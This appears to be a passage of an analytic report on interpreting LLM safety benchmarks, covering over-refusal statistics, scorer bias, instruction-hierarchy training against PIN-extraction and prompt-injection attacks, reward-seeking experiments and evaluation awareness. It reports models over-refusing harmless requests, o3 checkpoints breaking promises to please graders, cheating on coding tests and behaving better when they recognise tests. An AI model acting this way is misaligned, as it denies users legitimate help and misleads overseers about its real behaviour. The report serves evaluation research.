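A model can lower its unsafe rate by refusing more requests of all kinds. Llama 2, for example, refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, saying it could not help harm a living being. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a benchmark with only harmful prompts cannot detect it.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use signal detection theory to separate better judgement from a greater readiness to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

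d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily. Here are three invented checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, refuses more readily | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
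| Later, separates better | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0.00 |

Both later checkpoints would get the same score on a benchmark of harmful prompts, but only the second is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these formulas to 13 models under different system prompts. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing (average c of 0.302) than when it emphasised answering (0.553). Changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. They did not study training, and their three frontier models responded to only 28 to 30 requests each. But because a system prompt can change how readily a model refuses, a company has reason to test with its own.

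The Olmo figures give a rough example of this analysis. Between the two checkpoints, safe answers on HarmBench rose from 73.5% to 89.7%, while refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless requests rose from at most 0.3% to at most 7.7%. If every safe answer and every unanswered harmless request counts as a refusal, d′ falls from about 3.4 to 2.7 and c from about 1.1 to 0.1. On these figures, the later checkpoint refuses far more readily and separates harmful from harmless requests less well. However, the two sets of prompts differ in style, and small differences in a refusal rate near zero change d′ a lot. If the earlier checkpoint had refused about 2% of the harmless requests, d′ would be the same for both.

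Other training experiments show the same pattern. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training led Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B to resist more than 90% of attacks, but also to refuse more than 20% of harmless requests that looked toxic. The study's explanation is that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts that it processes in a similar way. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), which covers supervised training and reinforcement learning, also finds that models often learn to refuse harmless requests that share words with harmful ones.

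But a model can be safe without over-refusing. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that look risky, Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% and complied with 11.70%. These models differ in training data and methods, which can improve d′, the measure of how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests. Within one training run, the two rates can still rise and fall together, so a reader needs both for each checkpoint.

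For users, extra refusals can outweigh the unsafe answers they prevent. Suppose 0.1% of turns are harmful requests and 2% are harmless requests that look risky. Moving from the first invented checkpoint to the second would prevent 15 unsafe answers per 100,000 turns and cause 300 needless refusals. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious the 15 answers would have been.

### Gains from general capability

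In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. If so, a developer could present ordinary progress in knowledge or reasoning as progress in safety. This concern applies to runs like Olmo's, which trained the model in mathematics and coding and had no separate safety set.

Later evidence shows that the link between safety scores and general capability depends on what the score measures. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and compared the results with tests of general knowledge. R-Judge, one of the four, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, one of the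 general-knowledge tests. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. That correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, so a strong correlation in a small sample may not hold in a larger one.

R-Judge's main metric, F1, also rewards indiscriminate caution. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

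F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, more than five of the 21 models with usable results.

Tests of models' behavior show a weaker and less consistent link between capability and safety. Among 21 models, Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable ones were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). With 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, likewise concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together.

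Greater capability can even lower a safety score. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. If further training makes a model better at using tools, it may complete more harmful tasks without being more willing to attempt them. The lower score would wrongly suggest that the model had become more willing, but it could still correctly predict greater harm, since a competent agent can do more damage.

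These correlations across models do not show how much of a gain between two checkpoints comes from capability. Separating refusals from failed attempts and listing capability scores beside the safety scores helps with that comparison. If a safety score improves while failed attempts increase and refusals do not, the improvement may disappear once the model becomes more competent.

### When a scorer's bias cancels

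Much of this evidence concerns the level of a score, but a company choosing between two checkpoints needs to know only the difference between their scores. If a scorer is equally harsh on both checkpoints, its harshness doesn't change that difference, so the 0.155 standard deviation in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study is not a margin of error for comparing checkpoints. Their rankings are more relevant because a scorer's overall harshness doesn't affect them, and models in the middle still changed places. But those models differed from each other more than two checkpoints from one run usually do.

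Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula that shows when the cancellation works. Applied to safety, let u be the true share of unsafe answers, p the share of unsafe answers that the scorer catches, and q the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

m = p × u + q × (1 − u).

Suppose a scorer flags a fraction p of unsafe answers and a fraction q of safe ones. If p and q are the same for two checkpoints, the measured difference in their rates of unsafe answers is (p − q) times the true difference. A scorer that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones therefore shrinks the true difference by 15% but keeps its direction. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer flags nearly everything, so its p is close to its q and it shrinks real differences almost to nothing.

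When training also changes p and q, the measured difference becomes

m₂ − m₁ = (p₁ − q₁)(u₂ − u₁) + (p₂ − p₁)u₂ + (q₂ − q₁)(1 − u₂),

where 1 marks the earlier checkpoint and 2 the later one. The second and third terms come only from changes in the scorer's errors, and they can reverse the result. Suppose the later checkpoint gives more unsafe answers but opens them with a disclaimer that often misleads the scorer:

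| | Earlier checkpoint | Later, same errors | Later, with disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Unsafe answers caught | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Measured unsafe rate | 13.5% | 15.2% | 11.6% |

When unsafe answers are rare, the measured unsafe rate depends mostly on how many safe answers are wrongly flagged. Suppose two checkpoints each give unsafe answers 1% of the time, and 90% of those are caught. If the share of safe answers wrongly flagged falls from 5% at the first checkpoint to 3% at the second, the measured unsafe rate falls from 5.9% to 3.9%. Shorter refusals that no longer discuss the harmful topic could be enough to cause this drop.

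Such reversals also happen with real judge models. Fiedler used one to compare two models' answers to biology exam questions. The better model was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind because the judge made more errors on that model's answers. The same arithmetic would apply to a safety test.

Safety tests show that a scorer's errors depend on style and on the model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. In Al Hasan and Biswas' study, two judge models' scores had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. The scores differed mainly on answers with disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety warning. One judge found harmful compliance in 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the other in 1.12%.

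Scorers that look for refusal phrases are especially likely to mismeasure safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) gave harmful requests to GPT-6 Luna and to DrugAgent, a research agent running on that model. Harmful requests rarely succeeded with either, at 2.7% for GPT-6 Luna and 1.3% for DrugAgent. But GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the requests and DrugAgent only 8.7%, so judging safety by explicit refusals would make DrugAgent look far worse.

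A judge may also favour models related to it, which can distort comparisons between developers. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both rated 40.0% of Claude 4.5 Opus's answers safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was 26.0% with the Gemini judge and 18.0% with GPT-4o. Claude therefore led with both judges, but by 14 points with Gemini and 22 with GPT-4o.

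Equal errors are more plausible for two checkpoints from one run than for competing products, because the checkpoints share a developer and most of their training. But further reinforcement learning can change answer length, the use of disclaimers and the wording of refusals, so the company should check whether the errors stayed equal.

### A procedure for checking a safety gain

The company should first save both checkpoints' answers to the same prompts, then label them again with a second scorer. This scorer should use a judge model from a different family and a different threshold, for example counting only specific, usable harmful details as unsafe. The two scorers will probably give different unsafe rates, so the company should compare how each rate changes between checkpoints. If the rate falls from 20% to 12% under one scorer and from 9% to 5% under the other, both changes are in the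 same direction. If it rises under the second, the gain under the first may depend on how that scorer treats a change in style.

Two scorers can agree and both be wrong, since both may miss unsafe answers behind the same disclaimer. People should therefore label a sample of answers from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint produced each answer. The sample should include answers that both scorers rated safe, because those include any unsafe answers that both missed. The company can use these labels to estimate p and q separately for each checkpoint. If either rate clearly differs between checkpoints, the company should correct the result using each checkpoint's own error rates, or rely on the human labels. A hundred answers may contain only a few unsafe ones, so the estimate of p in particular will be rough.

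The company should then report the results for each kind of harm separately, with the number of prompts beside each rate. In HELM's version of HarmBench, harassment has only 25 items, so one changed answer moves its rate by four percentage points. For privacy, hate and political topics, the company should write its own definitions and have people check the labels against them. An overall score weighted by how often its customers make each kind of request will be more informative than a plain average.

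Every unsafe rate also needs an over-refusal rate beside it, from harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. XSTest provides such pairs, and the company can add harmless customer requests that mention risky-sounding subjects. It should use the same harmless prompts for both checkpoints, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite refusal rates between 13% and 58% for a single model on different over-refusal benchmarks. The two rates together then suggest how to read the gain:

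| Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Steady or fall | Better separation, or more harmful attempts that fail |
| Fall | Rise | Greater readiness to refuse, perhaps with better separation |
| Steady | Fall | Better separation, which users may notice as fewer needless refusals |
| Rise | Fall | Less readiness to refuse |

In the second and fourth cases, d′ can show whether separation also changed, provided the company calculates it from explicit refusals and not from unsafe rates. Offering safe help instead of refusing can be the best response to a harmful request, but d′ counts it as a failure to refuse. The company should therefore report safe help separately.

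## Judging a reinforcement learning run that reports gains on both

Even when both scores hold up, a training run may have changed the model's behaviour only on tests that resemble its training. Two OpenAI papers from 2026 give enough detail to examine this. In one, the run taught a model which instructions to obey when they conflict, and in the other, it rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Both runs raised safety scores and at least one measure of instruction following, but neither paper reports rates from production use.

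### Teaching a model which instructions come first

An assistant receives instructions from several sources. The model's provider writes a system message, a developer adds instructions for a particular product, the user types a request, and tools such as web search return text that may contain instructions. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to prioritize these sources in that order, which OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy.

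The rule starts with the set of all possible replies, and each source narrows it in turn. If B is the set of replies still allowed and C is the set that obeys the next source, then

new B = B ∩ C if any reply is in both sets; otherwise B stays as it was.

Suppose the system message requires every reply to be in JSON, a data format. If the user asks for a joke, the model should reply with a joke in JSON. If the user asks for plain text, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request and keep using JSON.

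Each training task has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a conflicting message and a Python program that grades the reply. In one task, the system message contains a secret PIN and forbids the model to reveal it. A second language model, the attacker, writes a user message to extract the PIN. It tests the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it based on the result, within a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times, and the program rewards replies that keep the PIN secret. The attacks get harder to resist during training because the attacker always tests them on the latest version.

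The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so a failure probably doesn't mean that the model couldn't do the task. Guo and colleagues graded with programs because judge models make mistakes about such conflicts. In one of their examples, the system message specified lowercase sentiment labels and a developer message specified capitals. The model correctly answered "positive", but the judge model marked the attack as successful.

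A model can also keep a PIN secret by refusing every request that mentions one. To discourage this, some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and a refusal fails. Guo and colleagues tested what happens without these tasks:

| Training tasks | Robustness to conflicts | Harmless requests handled correctly | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
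| Without tasks that penalise refusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |

The second model scores better on robustness and safety, so a buyer who saw only those two columns would choose the less helpful model.

### How far the robustness gain carried over

Robustness here is the share of prompts with conflicting instructions on which the model obeys the higher-priority one. Across 16 benchmarks, it averaged 84.1% for GPT-5-Mini and 94.1% for the trained version, GPT-5-Mini-R. The paper separately lists scores for 12 benchmarks whose tasks come from outside IH-Challenge, and their average rose from 88.9% to 94.8%. If those are 12 of the 16, the other four, which use IH-Challenge's own tasks, gained about 22 points on average. The skill therefore carried over to other tasks, but the gain was much smaller, partly because the outside benchmarks had less room to improve.

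Results differ even more on prompt injection, where a web page or other tool output contains malicious instructions. The score rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks, but only from 0.88 to 0.91 on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

Guo and colleagues also recruited 127 remote workers to attack the models on IH-Challenge's tasks. Workers who succeeded against the same model on the same task split a bounty, usually $510. They broke GPT-5-Mini in 36.2% of cases and GPT-5-Mini-R in 11.7%, although they made more attempts against the latter (an average of 52 per case, against 33). This is good evidence that GPT-5-Mini-R had learned more than how to resist one attacker model, but the instructions it defended were of the same types as in training. Its resistance also has limits, because when the researchers trained a new attacker specifically against it, the attacker's success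 rate started low but climbed throughout training.

The benefits are not limited to OpenAI's models. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, an academic project, reports an improvement of about 20 points on conflicting instructions and a drop of up to 20 points in the success rate of attacks.

A company that already protects its product may gain less from this training. One common defence, repeating the system's instructions after the user's message, made GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable, so part of the benefit was available without training. With the trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, such defences generally added little robustness and reduced capability more. Some reduced both robustness and capability.

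### Safety with a policy in the system message

To measure safety, Guo and colleagues used OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult, safety-sensitive conversations meant to represent those in ChatGPT. They put a written safety policy in the system message, so that a user who asked for disallowed content was contradicting a higher-priority instruction. With the policy, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 6.6% for GPT-5-Mini and 0.7% for GPT-5-Mini-R.

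With the policy, GPT-5-Mini-R was safer than GPT-5-Mini in every category of content, whether or not GPT-5-Mini had the same policy, so the policy alone doesn't explain the gain. Helpfulness on these conversations did not fall, which is evidence against the model simply refusing more. The main experiment used a separate policy for each kind of content, but a single general policy gave the same improvement, so an operator wouldn't need to predict which kind of harm a user might ask about.

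These conversations are much closer to real use than a test about a secret PIN, and the results show that training on simple, checkable constraints can improve safety in cases that no program could grade. However, the 0.7% rate applies to hard conversations, not to production use, and only with a safety policy in the system message. The paper also doesn't explain how that rate fits with the model's average safety score of 0.957 in the table above.

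### Worse results on ordinary requests

Guo and colleagues also tested the models on a private set of economically valuable questions that represent ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5-Mini's answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 71% of comparisons, and GPT-5-Mini-R's did so in 66%. A second score, which rates response style by user preference, was 0.46 for GPT-5-Mini and 0.40 for GPT-5-Mini-R. Guo and colleagues call these differences slight regressions. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists them under the heading "No capability regressions".

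The paper gives neither the number of questions nor a margin of error, so the drop could be noise. If each model answered n separate questions, the standard error of the difference in win rates would be about 0.66/√n. A five-point drop would be about two standard errors with 700 questions, but only slightly more than one with 200. Using the same questions for both models usually makes the comparison more precise. The second score also fell, which makes chance less likely, although both scores may have fallen for the same reason, such as a change in style.

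A small loss on ordinary requests can affect more users than a large gain on rare conflicts. Suppose 1% of a company's conversations contain an instruction conflict. A ten-point gain in robustness would fix 100 conversations in every 100,000, while a five-point lower win rate on the rest would mean about 5,000 fewer answers that beat o1's. Many of those answers might be only slightly worse, and a single leaked password could do more damage than all of them, but customers would be more likely to notice the slightly worse answers.

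The cause of the drop is also unclear. GPT-5-Mini-R had extra training and GPT-5-Mini did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction-hierarchy tasks from that of further reinforcement learning in general. Guo and colleagues mixed in a small set of other tasks, such as writing and tool use, to protect the model's general abilities, and a larger share might have prevented the drop.

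### A baseline with equal compute

The second run has a control for this. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The first used OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning data. For the second, they replaced 5% of that mixture with conversations designed to reward 15 "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks. The first model is a compute-matched baseline, which shows what the same amount of training does without the new data.

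A language model wrote the conversations, and each tests one trait in one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one conversation, a user is writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. The criteria reward a reply that clearly withdraws the claim, invents no new citations and offers only claims the user can check.

The matched baseline isolates the effect of the new data, but users experience the whole change from the model they had before:

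change for users = effect of further training in general + effect of the new data.

A reader needs the starting model's score as well as the baseline's. For example, the starting model might score 60 on a test, while the baseline ends at 50 and the model trained with the new data ends at 58. The new data improved the score by eight points over the baseline, but users who switched from the starting model would get a model that scores two points lower.

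The beneficial-trait model improved over its baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that were not part of its training, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The evaluations cover deception, reward hacking, safety, health and mental health. The model improved on nine of ten health and mental-health evaluations.

Two further runs tested whether the gains depended on training on similar subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues left health and science out of the new data, and the health scores still improved. They then used only health conversations, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, on coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This transfer is stronger evidence than the count of 44, because a model can't learn about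 coding tests by memorising good answers to medical questions.

The gains also depended on what the training rewarded. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the original rewards, but none did when the researchers kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead.

Instruction following hardly changed. The beneficial-trait model scored 0.176 and the baseline 0.164, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to +5.9 percentage points. This is evidence against a large loss but not for a gain.

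*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an outside replication with open models, found similar improvements with GPT-OSS-20B but much weaker ones with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough to improve those models and that newer models had less room for improvement. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that the same method will help a different model as much.

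### Why 53 benchmarks are not 53 trials

The 53 evaluations overlap. A model that becomes more honest may improve on tests of deception, false claims and admitting mistakes, all because of the same change. This makes 44 or more favourable results more likely to occur by chance than if each evaluation were an independent coin toss, when the probability would be less than one in a million.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n results vary equally and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

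n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent results. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured correlations between 33 alignment evaluations across 13 OpenAI models and found an average of 0.107. That looks small, but with n = 53 the formula gives only about eight independent results. Eight coins land at least seven heads about once in 28 attempts, so a similar share of successes becomes much less remarkable. Eight is only a rough guide, since the correlation between scores across released models may differ from the correlation between changes in a single training run.

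Jagadeesh and colleagues consider the overlap part of their finding and suspect that a few general tendencies influence many kinds of good and bad behaviour. In their data, a single factor accounts for 28.2% of the variation between models, compared with 15–21% in shuffled data. If they are right, training can improve many behaviours at once, but the 44 improvements are partly repeated observations of the same change.

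The significance tests account for chance in the prompts and answers, and a correction limits false alarms across many tests, but they don't account for variation between training runs. Each version of the training appears as a single run, and repeating a run with the data in a different random order could shift many scores together. If the baseline run happened to score poorly, every comparison with it would look good. That is less likely because the run with helpfulness rewards scored about the same as the baseline on the ten representative evaluations.

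### What the second run measured near real use

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real ChatGPT conversations. The beneficial-trait model improved on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. Since the average across all 53 was 9.1 points, the other 37 must have gained about 11.5 points on average, more than three times as much. Part of that gap could arise because the two groups test different behaviours and a point may mean something different on each test. Even so, the 9.1-point average probably overstates the improvement users would see.

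On representative everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% for the baseline to 2.7%. That is 1,200 more refusals per 100,000 conversations, more than ten times the highest production rate that Williams and colleagues found for any of their nine kinds of unsafe content. Some of the extra refusals may be appropriate, but the paper doesn't report how many. Ordinary users may be more likely to notice this change than any other the paper reports.

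Refusals also rose on the alignment evaluations, from 13.2% to 23.9%. To check whether this explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that neither refused. Scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 test the same traits that the training rewarded. Across the other 13, the average gain is 0.061, and on four of them it nearly disappears:

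| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trained model | Change in score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |
| Deception about images and other media | 8.3% | 15.9% | +0.011 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |

Leaving out refusals can hide real improvement, since refusing may be the right response to some of these prompts. But in such cases users would get more refusals rather than better answers.

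In other cases, the answers themselves improved. In one example, a user plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, and asks only for calming films. The baseline listed some films. The trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urged the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist, and still suggested films. The trained model's answer would be more helpful to a user in that situation, but the paper doesn't show how often such situations occur.

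### Whether the models learned to please the grader

In either run, the model may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and produce it, rather than to behave well. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It differs from the reward hacking of constraint verifiers, where a model can pick up a rewarded habit without representing the grader at all. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so readers can't distinguish the two from high scores alone.

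To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs about what different parties want. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is

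gap = rate of promise-breaking when the grader is said to reward completion − rate when it is said to reward honesty.

A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often in the second case, which makes the gap negative. A reward-seeking model should have a positive gap. The researchers tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training:

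| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A model's good behaviour on a test can therefore depend on what it believes the test rewards.

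Højmark and colleagues found a weaker version of the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. Its preferences changed little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

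This shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it did so in the two runs above. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding settings they tested, and they used unfinished checkpoints that never became products. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result by comparing Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

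Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis with a simplified mathematical model, reached a similar hypothesis.

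An invented example shows why variety in training tasks might matter. Suppose a habit suited to one kind of task has an average advantage of 0.3 on that kind and zero on others, while thinking about the grader has an average advantage of 0.1 on every kind. Over 1,000 updates on a single kind of task, the specialised habit accumulates 300 units of reinforcement and thinking about the grader accumulates 100. If the 1,000 updates instead cover 20 kinds of task equally, each with its own specialised habit, each of those habits accumulates only 15 units, while thinking about the grader still accumulates 100.

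This complicates a common remedy for narrow training, which is to vary the tasks. Guo and colleagues varied theirs with the aim that only a model that respected the order of priority would do well on all of them, but a model that worked out what each program checked would do well too. Good traits may spread for the same reason. If every grader rewards honesty, honesty also works in every setting. The framework can help measure these pressures, but it doesn't show which trait spread in either of OpenAI's runs.

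The runs' results don't show whether the model learned a real skill or learned to please graders. We would expect smaller gains on prompts from real use if it had learned to please graders, but also if it had learned a real skill imperfectly. The health-only run makes it unlikely that the model learned only what medical graders like, but it could have learned that graders in general like honesty and then behaved honestly wherever it expected a grader. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to each model before and after training would provide much more direct evidence, but neither paper reports such a test.

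### A ladder of transfer evidence

The evidence from a training run can be arranged by how far it is from the training and how close it is to real use. Each step in the table rules out another way in which scores could rise without any benefit to users:

| Step | What a gain makes less likely | IH-Challenge | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | The model memorised the training examples | More robust to attacks not used in training | Trait score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 |
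| New task types | It learned only the trained tasks | Average on 12 outside benchmarks rose by about 6 points | 44 of 53 evaluations improved, as did 17 of 19 outside health after health-only training |
| Other scorers | It learned one scorer's preferences | Gains on benchmarks with judge models as well as programs | Gains with many scorers, including rubrics written by physicians |
| Human testers | It learned to handle only automated tests | Attackers' success fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, on trained task types | None reported |
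| Representative user prompts | The gain is limited to unusual or difficult requests | Win rate fell from 0.71 to 0.66 and preference score from 0.46 to 0.40 | Everyday refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% |
| Production rates | The gain disappears among real users | None reported | None reported |

The 16 evaluations with data from real conversations fall between new task types and representative prompts. They contain real requests, but they target particular problems such as deception and don't reflect the usual mix of requests. The Production Benchmarks also fall between the two because their conversations are deliberately difficult.

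A result on a higher step doesn't necessarily meet the conditions of the lower ones. The paid attackers in the IH-Challenge study were people, but they worked on the types of task the model had trained on. A reader should therefore ask what else stayed the same as in training, and also check which behaviour each result concerns. A lower win rate on ordinary questions contradicts a claim that the model became better for users in general, but it doesn't cancel the gain against attacks.

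The IH-Challenge evidence suggests that a product with a safety policy in its system message would probably resist more attempts to override its instructions if it used the trained model, but it doesn't show how many more. The company with the customer service system might want this if its system message contains confidential information. Before switching, it should have customers or staff compare the two models' answers to ordinary requests without knowing which model wrote which. The published win rates can't replace this test because they compare each model with o1, not the two models with each other.

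The evidence for beneficial-trait training covers a wider range of subjects but includes no human testers. It gives reason to expect more careful answers in difficult conversations and more refusals in ordinary ones. The company should read a sample of the new refusals from its own requests, because an overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish refusing to help with a scam from refusing to help with a refund.

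## Checking whether the model recognises the test

Further training can also make a model behave better only where it recognises a test. Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Suppose a model recognises a share r of requests as tests, and gives unsafe answers to those at rate a and to the rest at rate b. Its overall unsafe rate is

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

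A model may recognise nearly all of a benchmark's items as tests, so its score mostly reflects how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. It takes few ordinary requests for tests, so users mostly see how it behaves the rest of the time. Suppose training lowers the unsafe rate from 4% to 1% on prompts the model takes for tests and leaves it at 6% on other prompts. If the model takes 95% of benchmark items and 5% of similar user requests for tests, both before and after training, the unsafe rate falls from 4.10% to 1.25% on the benchmark but only from 5.90% to 5.75% in use. The benchmark score can also improve while the unsafe rates on both kinds of prompt stay the same, if the model learns to recognise more of the benchmark's items as tests.

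### Three measures of awareness

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. For evaluation detection, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a finished transcript and classified it as a real conversation or a test. For stated awareness, a judge model searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit remarks that this was a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The third measure was metagaming, or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the answer. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with alignment tests, which tempt a model to deceive or cheat, and with capability tests in mathematics, coding and question answering.

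| Measure | Test transcripts | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Stated awareness (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests. The detector relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved school assignments and users informally trying out the model.

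These tests did not include IFEval or the Challenging Prompts. IFEval's artificial constraints probably make it easy to recognise as a test. Because the Challenging Prompts are real, they may be much harder to recognise, so test awareness is not an obvious explanation for their poor record across the GPT-5 releases.

### Recognising a test without acting on it

The detector was asked directly whether a transcript was a test, but a model working on the task is not. A detection rate near 100% therefore shows that the transcripts contained clues, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed them while answering or behaved differently because of them.

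Across open models, the ability to detect tests predicts behaviour poorly. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran eight experiments on up to 37 models, covering detection, changes in safety behaviour and internal signals. Only one of 15 correlations between the different measures was significant. So a company can't infer how much a model's safety score overstates its safety with users from a high detection rate.

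A model can recognise a test without saying so, so checking its answers for stated awareness can miss cases. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six open models that partly separated test prompts from real ones. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no stated awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers did (correlations below 0.19). These prompts all came from one test, so there may have been too little variation for a stronger link to appear.

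A model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning never mentions one. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The difference persisted, at 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in the other. Because both models were trained to behave this way, the result shows that unstated awareness of a test can affect behaviour but doesn't establish how often it does in released models.

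### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

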